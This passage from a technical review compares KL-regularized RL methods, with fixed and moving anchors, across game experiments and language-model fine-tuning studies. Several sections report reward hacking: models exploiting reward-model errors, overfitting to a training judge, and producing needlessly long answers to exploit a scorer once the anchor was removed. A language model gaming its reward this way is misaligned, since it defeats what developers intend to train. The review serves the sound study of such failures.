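nats of its target, the final shortfall is at most log(2C)/(ηT). For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the original model does. With C = 6, η = 0.78 and an accepted shortfall of 0.01, this means 319 rounds, each accurate to about 4 × 10^−9 nats, and "most" means at least 81 percent of prompts.

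To bound the total number of gradient steps, Huang and colleagues assume that the reward and each response's score are both linear functions of the same fixed features. This models training only the last layer of a network. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps is then proportional to C · B³/ε³, where B is an upper limit on the size of the features and reward weights. The number of samples has an additional factor that depends on the number of features.

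The polynomial 1/ε³ falls below the exponential lower bound for the fixed reference only at extreme accuracy. At ε = 0.0001, 1/ε³ is 10^12, still more than the 57 billion steps in the lower bound. The two cross at a slightly smaller ε, and constants push the crossing lower.

In a small numerical run, Huang and colleagues changed the example so that the near-best reward was 0.8 and the original model gave the best response one time in 16. With a fixed reference and τ = 0.042, exact gradient ascent first reached a reward of 0.99 at step 7,364. With a reset every 100 steps and a penalty 30 times as strong, it took 2,911 steps, and with a reset every 10 steps it took 520. The runs with resets were about 2.5 and 14 times as fast, but the example was chosen to make the collapse visible.

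### Keeping both terms

None of the algorithms that Huang and colleagues analyze combines a lasting penalty toward μ with one toward π_t. They mention a variant by Guanghui Lan with a penalty toward the initial policy, but that penalty eventually disappears. They therefore compare only a fixed reference with a moving one.

With exact updates, that design has no coverage collapse. Each two-term update moves the policy further along the curve μ · exp(wr), so the best responses become more common every time. In the example with ε = 0.0001, if τ = 0.0001 and η = 1, the exact two-term update brings the policy within ε of the maximum after about 6,200 updates, and the probability of the best response rises steadily from 17 percent to 67 percent. The target is a fixed-anchor optimum, as in the collapse theorem, and only the method of approaching it differs.

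Real updates solve each step only approximately, so the inner loop matters here too. A two-term step is equivalent to a proximal step with a slightly stronger penalty and the adjusted reward r − τ · log(π_t/μ), so it has the same form as a round of resets. Under the linear assumption, the adjusted reward is also linear in the features. For a single prompt with exact gradients, the adjusted reward's weights never grow larger than those of the original reward, even if each inner loop stops early. The inner-loop convergence bound of Huang and colleagues therefore applies unchanged, and each two-term round is as easy to solve as a round of resets.

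The fixed term also helps to preserve coverage. Suppose there is one best response, y*. From any policy π_t, however inaccurate, an exact two-term step gives

π_{t+1}(y*) ≥ π_t(y*)^(1−a) · μ(y*)^a, with a = ητ/(1+ητ).

If earlier errors have pushed the best response below its original probability, the next step pulls it part of the way back. With the proximal term alone, the step is only guaranteed not to lower the probability further. A bound on the total number of gradient steps is still missing. Proving one would require tracking the inner errors across rounds, as Huang and colleagues do for resets.

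These benefits require several gradient steps around each proximal center. The proximal term has zero gradient at its center, so taking one step before moving the center is ordinary gradient ascent on the fixed-anchor objective, and the collapse theorem applies in full. Huang and colleagues report that inner loops of one to four steps are common in practice.

Clipping may not be an adequate substitute. In the paper's analysis, clipping limits the noise from large probability ratios, while the KL penalty makes the optimization easier. The paper leaves open whether clipping alone prevents collapse, so the usual combination of clipping with a fixed penalty has not been proved either to collapse or to avoid it.

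Fitting log probabilities by least squares is another way to carry out each round. Huang and colleagues study a method that samples pairs of responses from π_t and fits the difference in their log probabilities to the difference in their rewards. Under the linear assumption this loss is convex, so the inner loop cannot stall on a plateau like the one in their example. INPO's loss has the same form, but adds fixed log probabilities from μ to the regression target. This does not affect convexity, so a two-term method can keep its fixed target and still have an easy inner problem.

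### The reward ceiling

Even with perfect optimization, a fixed target limits the final reward. Let p be the original model's probability of giving a best response, and let q be the original model restricted to its best responses. Then q earns the maximum reward, r_max, and KL(q‖μ) = log(1/p), so its score on the fixed-anchor objective is r_max − τ · log(1/p). The optimum π* scores at least as well, and its penalty is never negative. Hence

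r_max − E_π*[r] ≤ τ · log(1/p).

At τ = 0.03, the loss is at most 0.05 if the original model gives a best response one time in six, and at most 0.41 if it does so one time in a million. The largest possible losses are 0.024 and 0.31, respectively. They occur when all the other responses have the same reward, roughly τ · log(1/p) below the maximum, where p is the original model's probability of giving a best response.

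For a pass-or-fail reward, the ceiling often doesn't matter. Suppose the original model gives a correct answer with probability p of one in a million. At τ = 0.03, that answer ends up with all but about three billionths of the probability, because the reward gap of 1 is much larger than τ · log(1/p), which is about 0.41. At τ = 0.1, it ends up with only about 2 percent. The loss is large only when the alternatives score within about τ · log(1/p) of the best response.

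Resets remove the ceiling for both real improvements and exploits. Suppose the original model almost always gives an answer with reward 0.7 and once in a million times gives one with reward 1. With a fixed anchor at τ = 0.03, the rare answer's share rises to 2.2 percent and stops there, while with resets it approaches 100 percent. If the rare answer is a real improvement, the anchor lowers the average reward by 0.29. If it exploits an error in the reward model, the anchor prevents 98 percent of the failures. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 in such a case, a developer would have to lower τ to 0.0036, where the general cap on probability ratios is e^276, which is too high to restrict anything.

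## Experiments in games

In a small game, a computer can list every situation, calculate the equilibrium and measure how far a trained policy is from it. It can also calculate the policy's *exploitability*, which is how much an opponent who knows the policy could win from it beyond what perfect play would allow. These tests can confirm where training ends and how fast it gets there, but they provide little evidence about rare responses when there are too many possible responses to list. The largest game in which Sokota and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly has about 9,300 possible sequences of moves, far fewer than a language model's possible two-token responses.

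### A fixed magnet in small games

The simplest tests used games in which each player moves once. Sokota and colleagues took four positions from a two-player version of Diplomacy, a board game with simultaneous moves, and used a published network to assign a payoff to every pair of moves. Each player had between 35 and 50 possible moves in three of the games and four in the other. The magnet was uniform, so the fixed penalty rewarded randomness. With the largest step size the convergence theorem allows, the divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrank exponentially in all four games, and faster for larger τ. Two other algorithms also converged exponentially, but more slowly. All three converged faster with steps larger than their theorems allow, which fits the earlier calculation that the best step size in rock-paper-scissors is 12τ.

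In a harder version, each player learned only the reward for the move it had just sampled. No theorem covers this case, but magnetic mirror descent approached the equilibrium when the step size shrank over time. It generally did better with a running average of each move's rewards, which is biased, than with unbiased but noisier estimates. A neural network's value estimates are usually biased too, so this result is mildly encouraging for larger systems.

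The games with several moves were Kuhn poker (54 sequences of moves), Dark Hex on a 2×2 board (471), Liar's Dice with four-sided dice (8,176) and Leduc poker (9,300). In Dark Hex, players cannot see their opponent's stones. When the algorithm updated plans for the whole game, as the theorem requires, it converged exponentially in all four games.

Sokota and colleagues then updated each decision separately, with η = τ/10. Their convergence theorem does not cover this method, but the policy reached the regularized equilibrium in all four games at every coefficient they tried. Its distance from the equilibrium sometimes rose for a while but fell roughly exponentially over long stretches. This result is the most relevant to conversations with a language model, although the games were very small.

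A fixed magnet usually leaves the policy somewhat exploitable, because the regularized equilibrium is not the equilibrium of the original game. In a single-move game with N moves and a uniform magnet, a best reply can gain at most τ · log N. This bound holds because the regularized policy maximizes payoff minus penalty, and no policy's penalty exceeds τ · log N.

The actual gain can be much smaller. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which every win or loss involving paper counts double, and measures *NashConv*, the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. NashConv is 0.67 if both play uniformly. Solving the regularized game lowers it to about 0.08 at τ = 0.2 and 0.016 at τ = 0.05. The anchor causes this remaining exploitability, much as it limits reward in ordinary training, and further training does not remove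 it.

### A shrinking coefficient or a moving magnet

Sokota and colleagues tried two ways to approach the unregularized equilibrium. The first shrank the coefficient in proportion to 1/√t, so in Leduc it fell from 5 to 0.05 after 10,000 updates. The second held the coefficient at 1 and moved the magnet toward the current policy after every update, using a geometric mixture that gave the current policy a weight of 5 percent. After 100 updates, the original magnet's weight was 0.6 percent.

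Exploitability kept falling under both changes, and in some games it fell much faster with the moving magnet. Both were competitive with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard way to solve poker-like games, but an improved version of CFR still did best. In Leduc, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier method with similar regularization had needed 200,000. Results were weaker when the algorithms learned from sampled games. CFR generally did better there when both it and the algorithms used unbiased estimates without noise reduction.

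Holeček and Lisý know of no convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent with either change. The convergence guarantee for Magnetic Preference Optimization covers a different schedule, in which the magnet stays fixed until each stage has converged. Both changes give up the fixed target, so they are useful for solving a game but not for keeping a policy close to its original model.

### Neural networks in larger games

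Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks on 3×3 Dark Hex and on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. They added both terms to PPO. The coefficient and the step size again shrank in proportion to 1/√t, reaching 0.05 after 10 million steps, so the experiment does not test an anchor of constant strength.

Calculating exact exploitability would have taken too much computation, so they estimated it by training a new opponent against each finished policy for 10 million steps. In the table, 1 means that this opponent always won and 0 means it broke even. A better opponent might win more, so the figures tend to understate the true exploitability. Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) is an older method designed for games with hidden information.

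| Policy | 3×3 Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO, 10 million steps | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| NFSP, 10 million steps | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, 1 million steps | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, 10 million steps | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The PPO baseline was penalized for moving away from its previous policy, but it still ended up more exploitable than random play. This agrees with the theory that a proximal term alone does not stop a policy from cycling. The size of the gap between PPO and Sokota and colleagues' method is less reliable, because they tuned their method's two coefficients but left the baselines at default settings.

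The methods looked much more alike when they played each other. In Dark Hex, magnetic mirror descent beat PPO in only about 56 percent of games, although the specially trained opponent beat PPO every time. Head-to-head win rates, which are often used to compare language models, can therefore hide a severe weakness.

### NashDreamer

Holeček and Lisý kept the magnet fixed while training neural networks on larger games. Their system, NashDreamer, learns a simulator of a game and uses it to generate extra training data. They ran two training methods with and without the simulator. One was magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet and a coefficient of 0.2, in which PPO's clipping and a small KL penalty limited each update. The other was Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), which subtracts a log ratio to a reference policy from the reward and adds the opponent's log ratio so that the game stays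 zero-sum. RNaD periodically resets the reference to the current policy and, in theory, reaches the unregularized equilibrium.

The table gives approximate NashConv after 30,000 training batches, averaged over ten runs. To estimate it, Holeček and Lisý trained ten opponents for each side and kept the most successful, so these figures are also lower bounds. Goofspiel is a bidding game played with cards.

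| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed magnet | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Fixed magnet with simulator | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| RNaD | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| RNaD with simulator | 0.17 | 1.17 |

In Goofspiel, the fixed-magnet run without the simulator improved by 0.01 over the last 10,000 batches, while RNaD improved by 0.09. A fixed magnet that leaves the policy exploitable would produce this pattern, but so could a poorly chosen coefficient or slow learning. In Battleship, the fixed magnet did better, and its runs were still improving at the end. It also converged faster than RNaD in the small games.

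The comparison cannot isolate the effect of keeping the magnet fixed, because RNaD applies the penalty in a different place as well as resetting its reference. Holeček and Lisý also deliberately left the magnet's coefficient untuned. Their version of magnetic mirror descent divides advantages by their standard deviation, so the anchor's effective strength changes during training, as it does in Direct Advantage Regression.

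### Search anchored to human play

Two projects on the full seven-player game of Diplomacy are a closer parallel to language models, because they used a network trained to imitate human players as μ, whereas a uniform magnet contains no behavior worth preserving. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied the anchor while the program was choosing a move. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) kept it throughout self-play training.

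Both projects used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and must signal alliances through their moves. To do well, a player must understand the other players' conventions, and a program that learns only by playing against itself may settle on conventions that no human uses.

The search method, piKL, considers up to 30 likely actions for each player on every turn. It repeatedly adjusts each player's policy to increase that player's expected value minus τ · KL(π‖μ). Bakhtin and colleagues prove that each adjustment is a mirror descent step on this regularized objective, with a step size that shrinks over time. Each step is therefore a two-term update, by the equivalence described earlier, and its proximal weight grows by τ at each iteration.

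Jacob and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, the limit on the average policy's divergence from μ approaches D/τ, where D is an upper bound on the reward. The R/τ limit therefore extends to a seven-player game. The guarantee of convergence to an equilibrium does not, because Bakhtin and colleagues' proof that the latest policy converges covers only two-player zero-sum games.

The effect of weakening the anchor was not a simple trade of human likeness for strength:

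- At τ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network.
- At τ = 0.001, it was less accurate than the imitation network, but it beat search with no anchor by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in accuracy.
- With no anchor, search still scored well but predicted human moves poorly.

In a varied pool of programs, piKL at τ = 0.001 averaged 32.9 percent of the points, compared with 31.3 percent for a similar search with no anchor. The gain is small, given standard errors of 0.7 percentage points.

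The pattern was similar in chess, where the usual tree search already applies an implicit KL penalty toward its starting policy, with the two distributions in the opposite order. For players rated around 1900, the imitation network alone predicted 53.2 percent of moves. As Jacob and colleagues weakened the penalty, accuracy rose to 54.3 percent and then fell to 52.4 percent. Accuracy may have risen at first because strong players plan ahead, which a pure imitation network does poorly.

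### Self-play anchored to human play

Search starts from the same human policy on every turn and leaves the network unchanged, so drift can't build up as it can during training. To test whether a fixed anchor prevents this drift, Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. Their method, DiL-piKL, draws τ at random for each player to represent a population in which some people follow human habits more closely than others. Diplodocus-High trained with τ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1.

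The table compares them with three other agents that used the same network architecture. The average score in a seven-player game is about 14 percent.

| Agent | Use of human play in training | Score against other programs | Score against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | fixed anchor | 28% | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | fixed anchor, lower minimum τ | 29% | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | opponents imitate humans; agent has no anchor | 18% | 23% ± 4% |
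| DNVI | starting point only | 15% | not tested |
| DORA | none | 13% | 13% ± 3% |

DNVI is the most informative comparison because it started from the human imitation network but had no penalty for moving away from it. When all the agents used the same search method at evaluation, DNVI and DORA moved further from human play as training continued. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human moves well. In this game, starting from a human-like policy was not enough to preserve its behavior, but adding a lasting penalty for moving away from it was enough.

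The scores against humans come from a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, in which each game had one agent and six people. Among players with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third on a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to show that either agent is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, but they disagreed about which one, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak".

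The anchor probably makes these agents play like humans mainly through their predictions of other players, and through a value network trained on games in which everyone stays closer to human habits. The limit on the agents' own moves is too loose to explain this, because after the first turn they act with τ = 0.0001, which caps probability ratios at e^10,000 if values lie between 0 and 1. The test of human likeness is coarse, since it checks only whether the policy's most likely move matches the human's. An agent that made a disastrous move once in a thousand turns would get the same accuracy score as one that never did.

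## Experiments on language models

Methods with a fixed anchor have beaten standard RLHF in several tests on language models, but there is much less evidence about how far the trained models moved from the original. Three of the four studies below report only win rates and benchmark scores in their main results, and the fourth measures divergence in a way that favors its own method. Most practical algorithms drop or change one of the two restraints. Calculations without a named source were made for this report.

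### Nash-MD on summarization

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarizing Reddit posts. They fine-tuned a T5 language model on human-written summaries to produce μ, and trained a separate 3-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 human comparisons. On test data, the preference model's predictions matched human choices about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 76 percent for a reward model of the same size.

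The practical algorithm, Nash-MD-PG, replaces each exact mirror descent step with one policy gradient step. The model writes a summary y, an opponent writes y′, and training moves the model's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y) · [ P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y)/μ(y)) ].

In Nash-MD-PG, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current model and μ. The exact algorithm also uses this mixture as the proximal center, but Nash-MD-PG instead puts the fixed KL penalty toward μ in the reward. Munos and colleagues justify this change by noting that, at the current policy, a penalty toward the mixture has the same gradient as a scaled-down penalty toward μ. Nash-MD-PG takes only one gradient step before the mixture moves, so it has no working proximal term, and only the learning rate limits the step size. Munos and colleagues say a more faithful version would take several gradient steps before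 moving the mixture.

Sampling from the mixture requires another approximation, because the exact mixture is defined over whole responses and normalizing it would require a sum over every possible response. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' predictions for the next token, normalize over the vocabulary, sample a token and repeat.

The two procedures can differ substantially. Suppose both models assign equal probability to two opening words, A and B, and agree on everything that follows A. After B, the current model gives one ending 99 percent probability and μ gives the other 99 percent. With equal weights, the exact mixture opens with B only 17 percent of the time, because every complete response that starts with B is unlikely under at least one of the models. The token-level version opens with B half the time, because it can't account for the later disagreement. This difference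 affects the opponent but not the penalty toward μ. Munos and colleagues leave its effect to future work.

PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model not used in training, judged 2,000 pairs of the trained models' summaries for each matchup, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The preference model used in training judged another 1,000 pairs. The mixing weight in the table is the share of μ in the opponent.

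| Mixing weight | Wins against original, PaLM 2 | Wins against RLHF, PaLM 2 | Wins against RLHF, training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 74.1% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 75.2% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 66.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| 1 (best response to μ) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 16.7% |

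A small share of μ in the opponent worked best. Munos and colleagues caution that a fair comparison with RLHF is difficult because the two approaches learn from different models of human preference. They present the experiment as an illustration of how to implement the method and did not tune each algorithm separately. The margin of error covers only uncertainty in the judging. The model with weight 0.25 scored 8 points below its neighbor at 0.125 and 4 points below its neighbor at 0.375, so ordinary variation between training runs may be about as large as the advantage over RLHF.

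The anchors were roughly similar in strength. The coefficient was 0.008 for the preference methods and 0.05 for RLHF, but the rewards have different units. Near an even match, one unit of the RLHF reward corresponds to about 25 percentage points of win rate, so the RLHF coefficient is equivalent to about 0.0125 on the preference methods' scale.

The last column of the table gives reason for caution about the training judge's results. Self-play beat RLHF in 74 percent of comparisons according to the training judge but only 49 percent according to PaLM 2. At weights of 0.625 and above, the two judges differed by less than 6 points. The strongest models had probably learned some preferences specific to the training judge, even though every run had a fixed anchor.

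Munos and colleagues suggest that the pure best response may have been "preference hacking" by overfitting to the judge's view of one opponent. The results fit better with the model having had little left to gain. The two judges almost agree about it, which would be surprising if it had exploited one of them. Its opponent never improved, so once it reached a win rate of 94 percent, it could gain at most another 0.06. At τ = 0.008, another 7.5 nats of divergence would cancel that gain. Against an opponent that also improved, training would still have rewarded the model for getting better.

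### What a win rate implies about divergence

Munos and colleagues do not report KL divergence from the original model separately. They label the training judge's scores "regularized", which would mean the scores include the KL penalties. But a policy's regularized score against μ cannot exceed about 1 + τ log τ, which is 0.961 at τ = 0.008, and the published scores reach 0.986. These therefore appear to be plain win rates, and readers cannot calculate the divergence from them.

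The limit of 0.961 comes from a fact that also makes win rates more informative. If a judge's two verdicts on a pair add up to 1, then the average response from μ wins half its comparisons with μ. The widest possible spread of individual win rates is an even one between 0 and 1. The cheapest way to win more often, measured in KL divergence, is to shift probability exponentially toward the responses that win most. For a win rate p above about 0.9, this takes at least

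log(1/(1−p)) − 1 nats.

The minimum KL divergence from μ is 1.3 nats for a 90 percent win rate and 2.9 nats for 98 percent. At 77 percent, where the short formula is inaccurate, the exact minimum is 0.5 nats. The better Nash-MD models must therefore have moved about 3 nats or more from μ. A win rate sets no upper limit, because a policy can also move in ways that do not affect the judge's preferences. The equilibrium's limit, 1/(2τ), is 62.5 nats at τ = 0.008, so the experiment leaves a very wide range of possible divergences.

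### INPO over three rounds

INPO's loss regularizes toward both the original model and the recent policy. Zhang and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and trained it for three rounds, each with new prompts. In each round, they generated eight responses per prompt with the current model, then used a preference model to find the best and worst in a tournament of eleven comparisons. They trained on that pair only if the best response also beat the worst in a direct comparison.

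The table compares INPO with two other methods that use the same preference model. Iterative direct preference optimization (DPO) collects new preference pairs in each round and trains on them without a separate reward model. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) treats training as a game whose objective has no KL penalty. AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are the percentage of wins against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length. Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of wins against an older GPT-4 on technical questions, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

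| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (supervised) | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO without the fixed anchor | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| INPO | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

Regularizing toward the fixed original model added about one point on each of the first two benchmarks. It also improved scores on all three when a conventional reward model supplied the preferences, including gains of 2.2 points on AlpacaEval and 1.1 on Arena-Hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this regularization helps, but they give no margins of error for these small gains.

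The ablation was also too short to show much about long-term drift. The proximal term had a weight of 0.005, and the fixed term had a third of that, so τ = 0.0017. If win rates stayed constant, three exact updates would take the policy to μ · exp(422 × win rate) with the anchor and μ · exp(600 × win rate) without it. With more training, the anchored run's multiplier would also approach 600. Removing the anchor for three rounds therefore changes the effective coefficient only from 0.0024 to 0.0017. A much longer run would show a larger difference, because the multiplier grows by 200 every round without the anchor.

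With such a small τ, the theory caps probability ratios at e^600 and the equilibrium's divergence at 300 nats, both too loose to be meaningful restrictions. The regression target is a gap of 100 nats between the winner and the loser, after the adjustments for μ and π_t. With a peak learning rate of 5 × 10^−7, the network probably stops far short of that gap, so the learning rate and the number of rounds may have restrained the model more than either penalty did. The proof also assumes randomly drawn pairs, while the experiment chose the best and worst of eight.

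Zhang and colleagues do not report the KL divergence from the original model, but they did test whether the trained model kept its other abilities. When training started from the supervised model, the average score on six academic benchmarks rose from 55.5 to 60.0, with most of the gain in truthfulness, grade-school mathematics and instruction following. When it started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through preference training, the average barely changed, from 57.8 to 57.9, but the score for following explicit instructions fell from 47.6 to 42.6. INPO's anchor to the original model did not prevent this decline, which was similar under iterative DPO and SPPO.

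### EGPO and Magnetic Preference Optimization in one test

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of algorithms for preference games. They started every method from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and trained for 10 epochs on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Another fine-tuned Gemma 2 model served as the judge.

Their version of EGPO replaces the two penalties with a single regression. For each response, the target is the log probability under μ plus the win rate divided by τ, and each gradient step moves the model partway toward it. If every response had its own adjustable probability, this step would exactly match the two-term update, with the step size serving as the proximal term. This requires pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses, most of which would be gibberish. Zhou and colleagues approximate uniform sampling by drawing each token from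 the ten most likely at a high temperature, which makes their probabilities more equal.

They used the same regression for online mirror descent, the update INPO is based on, and for a version of Nash-MD. Nash-MD-PG used its original policy gradient. For each method, they selected the two checkpoints that did best against the original model. The table gives the better of the two, and the range of EGPO's results over all pairs of selected checkpoints.

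| Method | Wins against original | EGPO's wins against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | 71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Online mirror descent | 72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| Nash-MD, regression version | 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |

The largest difference is between two implementations of the same algorithm. Nash-MD won 73 percent of its comparisons when implemented with the regression loss and 55 percent when implemented with the policy gradient. The policy-gradient version had won 98 percent in the summarization study, but the models, data and judges differed, so the 55 and 98 percent are not directly comparable. Still, practical results for Nash-MD depend heavily on the implementation. Zhou and colleagues also had to correct an error in a widely used software library, whose Nash-MD trainer sampled from the wrong policy when training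 only a small add-on to the model.

EGPO's advantage over Magnetic Preference Optimization is only 1 to 3 points. Magnetic Preference Optimization periodically resets its magnet, the policy it regularizes toward, so the test also compares a fixed target with a moving one. The fixed target did no worse in this short run. Magnetic Preference Optimization beat Nash-MD directly, despite doing slightly worse against the original model than Nash-MD did. Zhou and colleagues call this non-transitive, but the results don't form a cycle, because both methods beat the original model.

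The same judge supplied the training signal and the final verdicts, and Zhou and colleagues define its preferences as the ground truth. The experiment therefore measures how well each algorithm optimizes for that judge, but cannot show whether a model exploited the judge's errors. The comparison does not include KL divergence from the original model, and EGPO's 77 percent win rate implies only that this divergence was at least half a nat.

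### PPO with two KL penalties

He and colleagues tested two-term objectives with a single score per response instead of a preference game. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on demonstrations to produce μ, and the larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored its responses from 1 to 10. They first compared ordinary PPO with two variants on a dataset of helpful dialogue. Dual-PPO removes clipping and adds a penalty to the reward for moving away from π_t. Dual-PPO-Clip adds the same penalty but keeps clipping.

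| Method | Average score | Wins against original | Wins against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Dual-PPO | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Dual-PPO-Clip | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

He and colleagues take these results as evidence that combining the two restraints in one objective removes a limitation of PPO. But the runs also differed in other ways. PPO made four passes over each batch with a learning rate of 10^−6, while both variants made one pass with a learning rate three times as high. The penalty for moving away from the original model was also weaker in the variants. Multiplying their two parameters gives a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.006 for Dual-PPO and 0.009 for Dual-PPO-Clip, compared with 0.03 for PPO.

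It is also unclear how much the new penalty affected training. PPO usually calculates the penalties in the reward once, when the current policy generates the responses. At that point π equals π_t, so the log ratio between them is zero. The penalty toward π_t can affect training only if the program recalculates it after the first gradient step on the batch. Without recalculation, Dual-PPO would be PPO with a weaker anchor, no clipping and a different learning rate.

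Another test reversed the order of the two policies in the proximal penalty, so that the penalty averaged over responses from π_t. Training became steadier, but the final reward was lower. He et al. attribute this to more conservative updates, which leave less room to explore responses unlike those of the previous policy.

### Dual-regularized Advantage Regression

The main method of He and colleagues, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), avoids policy gradients. The current model writes four responses to each prompt. Training then imitates each response with a weight of

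(μ(y)/π_t(y))^α · exp(A(y)/β),

up to a maximum of 20. The first factor reduces the weight of responses that have already become much more common than under μ. The second favors responses with a high advantage A, which is the score minus the average for that prompt. In the main experiments α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, so the final coefficient toward the original model, αβ, is 0.005.

The next table shows how often each method beat the original model on summaries (TL;DR), helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are policy gradient methods that, like DAR, compare several responses to the same prompt instead of training a separate value model.

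| Method | Fixed coefficient | TL;DR | Helpful | Harmless | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.03 | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| RLOO | 0.03 | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| GRPO | 0.04 | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| DAR | 0.005 | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, using the best checkpoint. DAR's lead of 7.3 points over GRPO comes mostly from summarization, and the two are level on harmlessness within the margin of error. DAR also led in a repeat with a newer base model (Qwen2.5-7B), a different scorer and GPT-5.1 as the judge. It averaged 82.6 percent, compared with 76.7 for RLOO and 75.2 for GRPO.

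The clearest evidence in these studies that a fixed anchor matters comes from varying α on the helpfulness task. As He and colleagues lowered α, performance rose and responses became longer. At α = 0, with no penalty toward the original model, the model began to exploit the scorer with needlessly long answers, and 8 percent of its responses never reached an end marker. The proximal term was still in place but did not prevent this. Responses were already getting longer before α reached 0, which shows that weakening the anchor has a gradual effect. The chosen α, 0.1, was the lowest nonzero value in the search, and the chosen β was also the lowest in its range.

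Penalizing divergence from both the original model and a recent policy did not guarantee stable training. He and colleagues trained a variant of DAR that kept its objective and coefficients but replaced the weighted imitation with a policy gradient and removed the cap on weights. Its reward collapsed. Dual-PPO varied much more between runs than DAR. DAR's stability must therefore come at least partly from the weighted imitation and the cap.

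### Whether DAR improves the reward–KL trade-off

He and colleagues also claim that DAR achieves more reward for a given amount of KL divergence. Their plots do not establish this, because the plots show DAR's divergence from the geometric mixture of μ and π_t. A finished checkpoint is usually close to π_t, so its divergence from the mixture is at most about α times its divergence from μ. With α = 0.1, a model 20 nats from the original would appear on the plot at 2 nats or less. A valid comparison would measure every method's divergence from the same original model.

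DAR also regularizes less strongly toward the original model than its competitors do, with a nominal coefficient of 0.005, a sixth of PPO's and an eighth of GRPO's. Because DAR rescales advantages, a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower the coefficient to 0.0025 in units of the original score. The coefficient in those units probably keeps falling as scores bunch together near the top of the 1-to-10 scale. GRPO usually rescales its advantages too, so its nominal coefficient is easier to compare with DAR's than PPO's is.

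The cap on weights weakens the anchor further. At β = 0.05, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the maximum weight of 20. For a response one standard deviation above average, the uncapped weight is e^20, and the penalty toward μ would have to reduce it by a factor of e^17 before the final weight changed. With α = 0.1, that happens only once the response is e^170 times as likely as it was under the original model. The anchor therefore has almost no effect on clearly good responses. The algorithm comes close to imitating all above-average responses equally and ignoring the rest, and the formula for its final policy no longer applies.

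A weak anchor may not explain all of DAR's advantage. He and colleagues searched GRPO coefficients as low as 0.001 but used 0.04, the same value as in the paper that introduced GRPO. They report that DAR's win rate on helpfulness was robust to changes in β. If that test covered their full search range, the strongest setting had a nominal fixed coefficient of 0.05, slightly above GRPO's.

An experiment on HelpSteer2, a dataset of general requests, is more favorable to DAR. In it, He and colleagues started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and used a reward model trained on human preferences. They set both α and β to 0.5, which gives a nominal fixed coefficient of 0.25, above the 0.05 for RLOO and 0.03 for GRPO, although the units may differ. The cap here affects only responses at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, or about 7 percent if scores follow a bell curve. DAR won 54.2 percent of length-adjusted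 comparisons with the original model, while RLOO won 52.3 percent and GRPO 50.5 percent. DAR's answers were slightly shorter than the original model's. Its gains are much smaller than in the main experiments, but they are harder to attribute to weak regularization toward the original model or to longer responses.

A convincing test of DAR would regularize every method toward the same original model, with the strength measured in the same units. The experiments so far do not show whether DAR would outperform the other methods in such a test.

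### Memory, computation and tuning

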